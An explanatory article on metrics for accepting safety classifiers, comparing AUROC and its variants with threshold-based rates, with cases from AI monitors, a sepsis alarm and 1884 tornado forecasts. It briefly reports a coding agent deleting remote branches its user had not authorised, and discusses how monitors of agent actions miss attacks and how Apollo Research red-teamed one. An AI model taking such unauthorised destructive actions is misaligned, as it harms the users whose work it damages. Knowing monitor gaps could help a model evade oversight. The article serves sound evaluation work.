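# Threshold-free and threshold-based performance metrics as acceptance criteria for safety classifiers

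## What is decided when a safety classifier is accepted or rejected?

A safety classifier is a model that scores an input, an output or a record of an action for harm, and triggers a block, a warning or a human review when the score is high enough. Companies that run large language models place such classifiers between the model and its users, and hospitals run similar software over patient records. Before a classifier goes into use, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, based on its results on labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. Two kinds of measure usually summarise those results. Threshold-free measures, the best known being AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), describe how well the scores rank harmful cases above benign ones across all possible cut-offs. Threshold-based measures describe how the classifier performs at one cut-off, such as the share of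 harmful cases it catches.

### Three classifiers at work

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter meant to catch requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The filter is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states instead of its text. It takes very little extra compute because Gemini already computes those states to answer. When the probe's score passes a set level, the system can intervene instead of letting the answer continue. Harmful requests are hard to identify because a request to attack a system looks a lot like a request to defend one, and the system should still answer legitimate questions, such as a student asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

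A tool-call monitor runs later, when a model is about to act. In manual approval mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes a classifier that approves actions in the user's place. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks what the user did not authorise. It is meant to prevent incidents such as one in which a user asked for old branches to be cleaned up and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server. A quick first stage flags actions readily, and a slower second stage re-examines only the flagged ones. Each stage returns a yes or no rather than a score, so its strictness is set by the wording of its instructions, such as "err on the side of blocking",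 instead of by a numerical threshold.

The medical case is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the hospital-software company Epic Systems, gives patients a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score gets high. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025.

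### Score, threshold and the four outcomes

A safety classifier gives each case a score and flags the case if its score is above a threshold. Once someone sets the threshold, each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether it is flagged. Suppose a language model receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 50% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the benign ones.

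| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives, or misses) | 1,000 |
| Benign requests | 9,990 (false positives, or false alarms) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- The **true-positive rate** is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: 500 / 1,000 = 50%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning writers often call it recall.
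- The **false-positive rate** is the share of benign cases that it flags: 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%. Medical papers usually give specificity, which is one minus this rate, here 99%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are harmful: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 500 / 10,490 = 4.8%.

So there are about twenty false alarms for every correct flag, from a classifier that leaves 99% of benign requests alone. The true-positive and false-positive rates each come from a single row of the table. Precision mixes the two rows, and therefore depends on how many harmful requests arrive:

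precision = (prevalence × true-positive rate) / (prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is nearly worthless here. The classifier in the example is 98.95% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the general population.

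A classifier's operating point is its pair of true-positive and false-positive rates at one threshold. In the example, these are 50% and 1%. Moving the threshold moves both rates in the same direction, and a prostate screening case in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* shows how bad the trade-off can be. Doctors can use PSA density, a measure based on a blood marker, to decide who needs a biopsy. A cut-off of 0.08 flags 98% of men with the disease and 84% of men without it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raises these rates to 99.6% and 97%, so nearly every man tested gets a biopsy.

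For a language model, a false-positive rate of 1% is high compared with the best published figure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filter against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the filter would flag 500 requests per million, including any correct flags, instead of 10,490. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cyberattacks look harder to separate from ordinary use. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in their test and 6.7% of harmless questions about security.

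### Why the data come in three parts

Developers fit the classifier on training data. They set its threshold on a second group of labelled cases, the calibration set, and estimate its error rates on a third, the test set. Machine-learning papers mostly call the second group validation data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers "tuning data" because "validation" already has another meaning in its rules on device quality, as McDermott Will & Emery's *AI/ML-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

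Training cases are kept out of the test because a model can fit the quirks of the cases it learned from. A threshold can also fit the quirks of the cases used to choose it, but people are less careful about this. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire and treated the pool as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, picked the cut-off that looked best in each sample, and measured its accuracy on that same sample. On average, this overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and by 1.8 points with 1,000. The questionnaire was the same throughout and nothing was trained, so the inflation came entirely from choosing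 and evaluating the cut-off on the same people. Small samples are also realistic, since an earlier review that Levis and colleagues cite found a median of 194 participants in studies of depression screening tools.

Testing on separate cases from the same pool protects against this, but not against peculiarities of the pool. For that reason, Kramár and colleagues made their test data different from their calibration data. No prompt appears in more than one set, and the ordinary traffic consists of non-coding prompts in the calibration set and coding prompts in the test set. According to McDermott Will & Emery, the FDA similarly asks for test data from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data.

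An outside tester can also keep the test cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's monitor and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks to learn from. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The post also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the secret attacks with those Anthropic had used to strengthen the monitor, so the result on the secret attacks alone is more trustworthy.

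### Better than a rival, or good enough to use

The same test results can be used to judge which of two models is better at telling harmful cases from benign ones, or to decide whether a particular model may go into use at a particular threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the first kind of evaluation learner-centric and the second application-centric. They argue that machine-learning researchers mostly do learner-centric evaluation, while the EU's AI Act calls for application-centric evaluation.

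The sepsis alarm shows that choosing between two versions of a classifier is a different decision from choosing whether to use one at all. Wong and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the same patients, and the new one did better on every metric, at every threshold, in all four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version still missed the other 40%, and its precision was between 13% and 26%, so most of its alerts were false. A hospital that has to choose between the versions should take the new one. Whether it should run the alarm at all depends on how many false alerts its nurses can work through, which cannot be determined by comparing the two versions.

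A model with a higher AUROC can still have lower precision. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four sites (0.92) and a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC (0.85) but a higher precision (26%), mostly because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, after each site had tuned the model on its own records. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. A hospital therefore has to approve the model together with a threshold, for its own patients.

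A classifier can also be worth deploying when an alternative has a lower error. In the test by Kramár and colleagues, a language model instructed to act as the classifier had a weighted error of 2.04%, against 2.64% for their selected probe, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind still put probes into production. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of answering it.

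### Acceptance criteria and the cost of getting it wrong

An acceptance criterion is a condition, fixed before the test, that a classifier must meet to be deployed. It might require a classifier to flag at least 80% of the harmful requests in the test set and at most 0.5% of the benign ones. The classifier in the example above would fail both requirements. The condition has to be fixed first because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can choose one that the classifier already meets. The threshold must not come from the test data for much the same reason.

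Regulators have begun to write this into their rules. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". (A threshold here is the value a metric must meet, not the score above which the system flags a case.) The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no numbers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the technical standards now in preparation will define that level, which leaves the choice largely to the provider.

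American device regulation specifies the consequences of failure more concretely. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can submit planned software updates for review in advance. Healthcare Dive reports that one of the FDA's examples is an intensive-care alarm retrained to give fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. If an update misses the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

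A test on limited data can lead to accepting a classifier that should be rejected, or rejecting one that should be accepted. A wrongly accepted classifier fails to meet the criterion once it is in use. Its misses mostly harm people who had no part in the decision, such as the company whose network is attacked or the patient whose treatment starts late. For sepsis, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality with each hour of delay. Excess false alarms affect legitimate users, whose requests the system refuses, and the staff who have to check the alerts. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the system does next. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another approach.

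Someone has to decide how much missed attacks matter relative to false alarms, and the weights they choose are easy to misread. When Kramár and colleagues set their threshold, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. With 999 benign requests to each harmful one, as in the example, this weighting treats a single missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms, so it doesn't imply indifference to attacks.

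How much harm a wrong rejection does depends on what protects people without the classifier. Claude Code's monitor let through 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic judged the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step back for users who read every prompt carefully. On that reasoning, the same error rates are acceptable for the first group but not for the second.

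Anthropic later tested how many users belong to the careful group. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session's approval prompts. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code, so the true gap may well be smaller. But it would have to be far smaller for rejecting the monitor to be the safer choice for a typical user.

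Wrong rejections are also harder to discover than wrong acceptances, because nobody counts the attacks that a rejected classifier would have caught. Developers can get around this by running a classifier on live traffic and recording its flags without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% figure this way.

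## What does a threshold-free score measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC, the usual threshold-free measure, equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. Many papers shorten the name to AUC, and medical papers often call it the c-statistic.

### Building the curve and counting the pairs

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) gives an example with twelve scored cases. If we reverse the scores so that higher means more harmful, the four harmful cases score 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the eight benign cases score 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls.

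| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | Benign cases flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |

As the threshold falls, each harmful case it passes moves the curve up by a quarter, and each benign case moves it right by an eighth. If all the harmful cases ranked first, the curve would run straight up the left side and then along the top, and the area under it would be 1. Scores unrelated to harm give a curve near the diagonal and an area near 0.5.

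Counting pairs gives the same area. There are 4 × 8 = 32 ways to pair a harmful case with a benign one. The harmful cases at 0.95 and 0.9 score higher than all eight benign cases, the one at 0.6 scores higher than six, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than two. The harmful case therefore scores higher in 24 of the 32 pairs, so AUROC is 24/32 = 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. The two methods agree because each benign case adds a strip to the area that is one-eighth wide and as high as the share of harmful cases scoring above it.

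*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) also describes AUROC as the average true-positive rate when every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% is treated as equally likely. Most of the problems with using AUROC as an acceptance criterion come from this averaging.

### What AUROC does not depend on

If the test set contained ten copies of each benign case, 80 in all, prevalence would fall from 33% to under 5%, but 240 of 320 pairs would still be in the right order and AUROC would be 0.75, as before. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence as long as the kinds of harmful and benign cases stay the same. Its calculation also doesn't include the threshold or how serious misses and false alarms are. Squaring every score would leave AUROC unchanged, since the order would stay the same.

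These properties make AUROC convenient for comparing models, even when one developer's classifier produces probabilities and another's produces unbounded scores, or when their test sets contain different shares of harmful cases. Nobody has to estimate how serious a miss is, and Hand lists as one of AUROC's merits that different researchers will get the same value from the same data. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) notes that if one ROC curve lies strictly above another, the classifier with the higher curve performs better at every threshold. In that case, the classifier with the higher AUROC is the better choice for any use.

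Curves often cross, though. When they do, the classifier with the larger area can be worse over almost the whole range anyone would use. Hand expects crossings to be common because developers improve classifiers in small steps and so tend to compare similar ones. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, in which one classifier's curve dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets.

AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores lie. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) studies detectors that flag images unlike those a vision model was trained on. The paper simulates nine detectors in three groups, with the same AUROC within each group. In the group with a perfect AUROC of 100%, one detector left a wide gap between the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images. Another left almost none,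 so a slightly misplaced threshold would have caused many errors. The paper proposes replacing AUROC with the area under the threshold curve, which averages both error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Lower is better, and these two detectors get 5% and 43% respectively.

Unlike AUROC, that measure changes when someone rescales the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors acknowledge, so a developer could improve it by stretching the scale without changing any rankings. The example is still a good warning that a perfect AUROC doesn't make the threshold easy to set, but the new measure is harder to recommend for comparing classifiers whose scores are on different scales.

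### What an AUROC of 0.95 can hide

The classifier in the running example catches 50% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. Suppose its benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its harmful scores a normal distribution with mean 2.326 and the same standard deviation. Take one score of each kind at random. The difference between them is normal with mean 2.326 and standard deviation √2, so the chance that the harmful one is higher is

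AUROC = Φ(2.326 / √2) = Φ(1.645) = 0.95

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. By the usual standards of machine-learning papers this is a good result.

A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.326, the value that 1% of benign scores exceed. This is also the mean of the harmful scores, so half of them lie above it. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.090, which only 22% of harmful scores exceed. At this higher threshold, if 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, the filter would catch 222 of them and block 999 benign ones.

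Raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 requires a mean of 3.290 for the harmful scores. The classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 1% and 58% at 0.1%. At 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged, it would catch 50%, roughly three times the 17% that the classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch.

False-positive rates below 1% take up one-hundredth of the horizontal axis, and they contribute less than 0.004 of the first classifier's 0.95 area under the curve. About 0.88 comes from false-positive rates above 10%, where the filter would refuse more than one ordinary request in ten, which no company would accept in a chatbot.

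The figures of 50% and 22% depend on the assumption that harmful and benign scores are equally spread out. In the last two rows of this table, AUROC stays at 0.95 and only the mean and spread of the harmful scores change.

| Harmful scores | AUROC | Caught at 10% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (mean 2.326, SD 1) | 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
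| Better separated (mean 3.290, SD 1) | 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| Widely spread (mean 3.678, SD 2) | 0.95 | 88% | 75% | 62% |
| Narrowly spread (mean 1.839, SD 0.5) | 0.95 | 87% | 16% | 0.6% |

The three classifiers with an AUROC of 0.95 perform almost identically at a false-positive rate of 10%. At 0.1%, one catches 62% of harmful requests and another catches almost none. The widely spread classifier also beats the one with an AUROC of 0.99 at that rate, because their ROC curves cross. Choosing between those two by AUROC would therefore mean picking the worse one for a filter this strict.

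Real scores may not be normally distributed. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the curves of real classifiers quite commonly dip below the diagonal near one end. The narrowly spread classifier's curve does this at the strict end, where at a false-positive rate of 0.01% it catches 0.0085% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than random flagging would. The two-normal calculation is therefore useful for seeing what performance is compatible with a given AUROC, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the true-positive rate directly.

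### The gap in measured results

Researchers who build detectors of machine-written text met the same problem in practice. A false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating, so the false-positive rate has to be very low. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) introduced a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The detector, Binoculars, divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another, and the paper compares this ratio with perplexity alone.

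Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely in how much machine-written text they catch at a low false-positive rate. On student essays, perplexity computed with a LLaMA model had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught 90% of machine-written essays at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 42% at 0.1%. On the same essays, the version of Binoculars built on LLaMA models had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, and it caught 100% and 99% at those two rates, to the nearest percentage point. In tests of other model combinations, two results had an identical AUROC of 0.9968 but detection rates of 32% and 60% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

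Hans and colleagues conclude that AUROC is "often uncorrelated" with the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is below 1%, but that is too strong for their results as a whole. The weakest detectors, with AUROCs from 0.26 to 0.94, mostly also caught very little at strict thresholds, though one had a true-positive rate of 56%. The claim fits much better among detectors with an AUROC above about 0.98, and published comparisons tend to be between detectors of that quality.

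Their strictest results are also less reliable than they look. They report detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but one of the main datasets has 2,500 human-written texts, so that rate amounts to a quarter of a text. The threshold therefore sits above the highest-scoring human text, and a single unusual text can move it a long way. The detectors date from 2023 and early 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what is detectable now. The mismatch between the two measures follows from the geometry of the curve, so it isn't outdated in the same way.

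### Partial and log-scale AUROC

If most of the area comes from false-positive rates that nobody would use, partial AUROC can exclude them by measuring the area over a limited range, such as false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average true-positive rate within it. For the running example this average is 0.375, which describes the classifier at strict thresholds far better than the full AUROC of 0.95 does.

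However, somebody has to choose the range, and when two curves cross, a small change in the range can change which classifier scores higher. Partial AUROC also uses less of the data. With 1,000 benign cases in the test set, the range from 0 to 1% covers only the ten that score highest, so the result is noisier than the full AUROC. Even within that range, the strictest thresholds get little weight, because nine-tenths of the range lies between 0.1% and 1%.

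Log-scale AUROC addresses this last weakness. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, use it for activation probes that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They plot the false-positive rate on a logarithmic axis and take the area under the curve from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They use this metric because ordinary AUROC can mask performance at low false-positive rates, and a true-positive rate measured at a single point is often too sensitive to noise.

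The running example's log-scale AUROC, divided by the width of its range, is 0.51, compared with 0.81 for the classifier whose ordinary AUROC is 0.99. The widely spread classifier scores 0.75 and the narrowly spread one 0.28, although both have an ordinary AUROC of 0.95. For these four classifiers, the measure distinguishes those that perform well at strict thresholds from those that perform badly, as intended.

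He and colleagues' results show the same stretching. Their baseline probe already had an AUROC of 97.40%. A new training method, which requires support for a flag from several parts of a conversation rather than from a few suspicious words, closed 31.2% of the gap to 100%, a gain of about 0.8 points that a reader could easily overlook. The same method raised the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% by 35.55% relative to the baseline, and log-scale AUROC by 16.80%.

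Readers used to ordinary AUROC can misjudge the log-scale version, because random scores get about 2% on it instead of 50%. On a set of biology conversations, one existing type of probe got 19.58% and the new one 68.29%. Even the lower figure is well above chance, though it would be below chance on ordinary AUROC. Half the weight still goes to false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, which are too high for most chatbots. The range also stops at 0.1%, so it excludes the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reported for its filter in production. A developer who expects to work at that level should extend the range downwards, which requires many more benign test cases.

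### AUPRC and the rule about rare classes

The other common alternative is AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A standard way to calculate it is to place the threshold at each harmful case in turn and average the resulting precisions. In the set of twelve, the harmful cases rank first, second, fifth and tenth, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/10. Their average is 0.75, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence.

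With ten copies of each benign case, AUROC stayed at 0.75. AUPRC falls to 0.55, because each benign case that outscores a harmful one now counts ten times against precision. In the two-normal example the effect is larger. If half of the test cases are harmful, AUPRC is about 0.95. At the example's prevalence of 0.1% it is about 0.13, for the same classifier with the same AUROC. (Random scores would get 0.001, since for them AUPRC equals prevalence.)

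AUPRC therefore brings in something that AUROC leaves out, the burden of false alarms when harm is rare. Many machine-learning papers go further and treat it as the better measure whenever one class is much rarer than the other. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this rule is wrong. They start by writing both measures in the same form, where each average runs over the harmful cases, with the threshold placed at each one's score:

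AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

For a given test set, AUPRC's division by the share of all cases flagged is the only difference between the two scores that depends on the classifier. That share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC penalises false alarms more heavily near the top of the ranking, while AUROC penalises all false alarms equally.

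Among the twelve cases, a benign case ranks directly above a harmful one twice, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 and then 0.3 and 0.2. Correcting either mistake puts one more of the 32 harmful-benign pairs in the right order and raises AUROC by 0.031. Correcting the upper mistake raises AUPRC by 0.038, but correcting the lower one raises it by only 0.011. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for mistakes between neighbouring cases.

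From this they conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on rarity alone. Cancer is rare in a screened population, but AUPRC gives the least weight to mistakes on cancer patients with low scores, the ones a test is most likely to miss. AUPRC fits well when a drug company can afford to test only the most promising molecules, because mistakes at the top of the list are then the expensive ones.

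They also warn that AUPRC can favor groups where positives are common. If a test set mixes such a group with one where positives are rare, the mistakes near the top of the ranking will mostly involve the first group, so improving AUPRC means mostly improving results for that group. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly kept whichever random change to the ranking most improved the chosen measure. Optimizing AUPRC favored the high-prevalence group and lowered AUROC in the other, while optimizing AUROC improved both groups together.

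Evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared results by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but where prevalence differed more, AUPRC tended to favour the group with more positives. The size of this effect correlated with the prevalence gap (0.714, p = 0.047), but across only eight combinations of dataset and attribute. The mathematical result is secure, but its importance in ordinary model selection is still uncertain. McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model, and found that papers often state the rule without a citation or cite work that doesn't argue for it.

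AUROC may still be the wrong measure for a safety filter. A filter that may flag only 0.1% of benign requests operates at the top of the ranking, which AUPRC emphasises, so in this respect it resembles the drug-discovery case more than the screening one. But AUPRC's weighting depends on the test set's prevalence, which is usually determined by how many harmful examples developers could collect. One of He and colleagues' test sets has about 7,000 harmful conversations and 11,000 benign ones, a prevalence of 39%. An AUPRC calculated on it would be a poor guide to performance on traffic in which one request in a thousand is harmful. For a filter with a fixed false-alarm limit, partial or log-scale AUROC covers the same region without depending on the test set's prevalence.

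### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand's 2009 paper makes a more basic complaint, that AUROC judges different classifiers by different standards. His argument starts from costs. Let c be the weight on a miss and 1 − c the weight on a false alarm. The loss at a threshold is then

loss = 2 × [c × prevalence × (1 − true-positive rate) + (1 − c) × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

(Flach and colleagues include the factor of 2 to put the loss on the same scale as an error rate.) For every value of c, some threshold minimizes the loss. Developers rarely know c exactly, so it is reasonable to average this minimum loss over a range of values of c, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

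Hand showed that AUROC can be converted into an average of this kind. The average smallest loss equals 4 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUROC) if the thresholds are distributed like the classifier's own scores. Each threshold is the best one for some value of c, so a distribution of thresholds is also a distribution of costs. Because classifiers differ in their scores, AUROC uses a different distribution of costs for each one. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

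For the two-normal classifiers, with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, 29% of the implied weight falls on trade-offs in which a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm when the AUROC is 0.95. When the AUROC is 0.99, 42% does. But how bad a missed attack is depends on the attack, not on how good the classifier is.

Hand's remedy, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. The default is Beta(2,2), a bell-like curve that peaks where misses and false alarms are equally bad. Hand gives examples in which AUROC and the H measure rank classifiers differently. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) say the measure is widely adopted and answer users' questions, including how to choose the distribution.

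Flach and colleagues accept Hand's algebra but dispute what it applies to. AUROC can be read as the chance that a random harmful case outranks a random benign one, and this meaning is the same for every classifier. Hand criticizes its use as an average of performance over thresholds. Flach and colleagues argue that the incoherence he finds in that use comes from his assumption that users always choose the best threshold for how they weigh each type of error. Users often can't, since a threshold that is best on calibration data may not be best on new cases.

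They therefore average over costs and thresholds separately. All values of c are equally likely, and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected loss then becomes

2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUROC) + (prevalence² + (1 − prevalence)²) / 2

which falls in a straight line as AUROC rises, with the same assumed costs for every classifier. AUROC is coherent on this reading, but the reading is an odd one for a safety filter. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.499 for a perfect ranking and 0.501 for the worst possible one. Nearly all randomly chosen cases are benign, so a typical threshold flags about half of the benign traffic however good the ranking is. A second version of their result folds prevalence into the cost weights and avoids this collapse, but it still assumes a threshold that no operator would set on purpose.

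In a later, more natural reply, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) show that several common measures are expected losses under different ways of choosing the threshold, and advise picking the way that matches what the user will know. The abstract of a talk by Flach (UCL ELLIS, 2014) describes a "rehabilitation" of AUROC for users who set the threshold by deciding what share of cases to flag. Hand's own paper contains a similar result. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average true-positive rate for any classifier is prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC.

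*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the H measure's distributional assumptions arbitrary, and the default, Beta(2,2), looks poorly suited to safety filters. In the running example, the weighting that Kramár and colleagues chose for their cyberattack probe treats one miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms. Beta(2,2) gives only 0.03% of its weight to ratios at least that lopsided. Hand does advise researchers to use their own distribution if they have views about the relative severity of the two errors, as developers of safety filters usually do.

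How far the objection applies depends on how the system uses its scores. According to *A better Beta for the H measure*, AUROC is incoherent when the decision about a case depends only on that case's score and the threshold. This is how a filter that blocks requests one at a time works. If a review team instead reads the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day, whether it reads a given conversation also depends on how the others scored. A measure of ranking is closer to what that team needs, but AUROC gives most of its weight to the ranking of conversations further down the list than the team reads.

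## What do measures at a threshold add, and how is the threshold chosen?

A review team can work down a ranked list, but a filter has to flag each request or let it through. In 1884, weather forecasters were arguing about how to score such yes-or-no decisions, and several measures in use today come from that argument.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the pooled results.

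| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that Finley would have raised his accuracy to 97.4% by withdrawing about half of his tornado forecasts at random. He would then have had 14 hits and 37 false alarms, and would have warned of only about half as many tornadoes.

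The forecasts were still far better than guesswork. Anyone issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random could have expected about two hits, and Finley had 28. Forecasters call this kind of advantage skill. It measures how far a forecast has moved from a stated reference towards perfection:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

The skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. A random forecaster who predicted tornadoes as often as Finley did would have been right 94.7% of the time, which gives Finley a skill of (96.6 − 94.7) / (100 − 94.7) = 0.36. Someone who always said "no tornado" would have made 51 errors to Finley's 95, which gives Finley a skill of −0.86 against that reference.

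The Heidke skill score is the version that uses random forecasts as its reference. It is named after Heidke, who wrote in 1926, but Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had derived it in 1888.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route in November 1884. Suppose that a share *i* of the forecasts come from someone who is never wrong, and the rest from someone who guesses, saying "tornado" with probability *q* whatever the weather. Then

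true-positive rate = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *q*

false-positive rate = (1 − *i*) × *q*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *i*, so Peirce's measure is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For Finley it is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. He did as well as someone who is infallible 52% of the time and guesses otherwise. Doctors call the measure Youden's J, after a 1950 paper by W. J. Youden, and meteorologists also call it the true skill statistic. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags everything, nothing or a random selection. On a ROC plot, it is the height of the curve above the diagonal.

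### Which measures depend on prevalence

Two more measures are common in work on safety classifiers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses)

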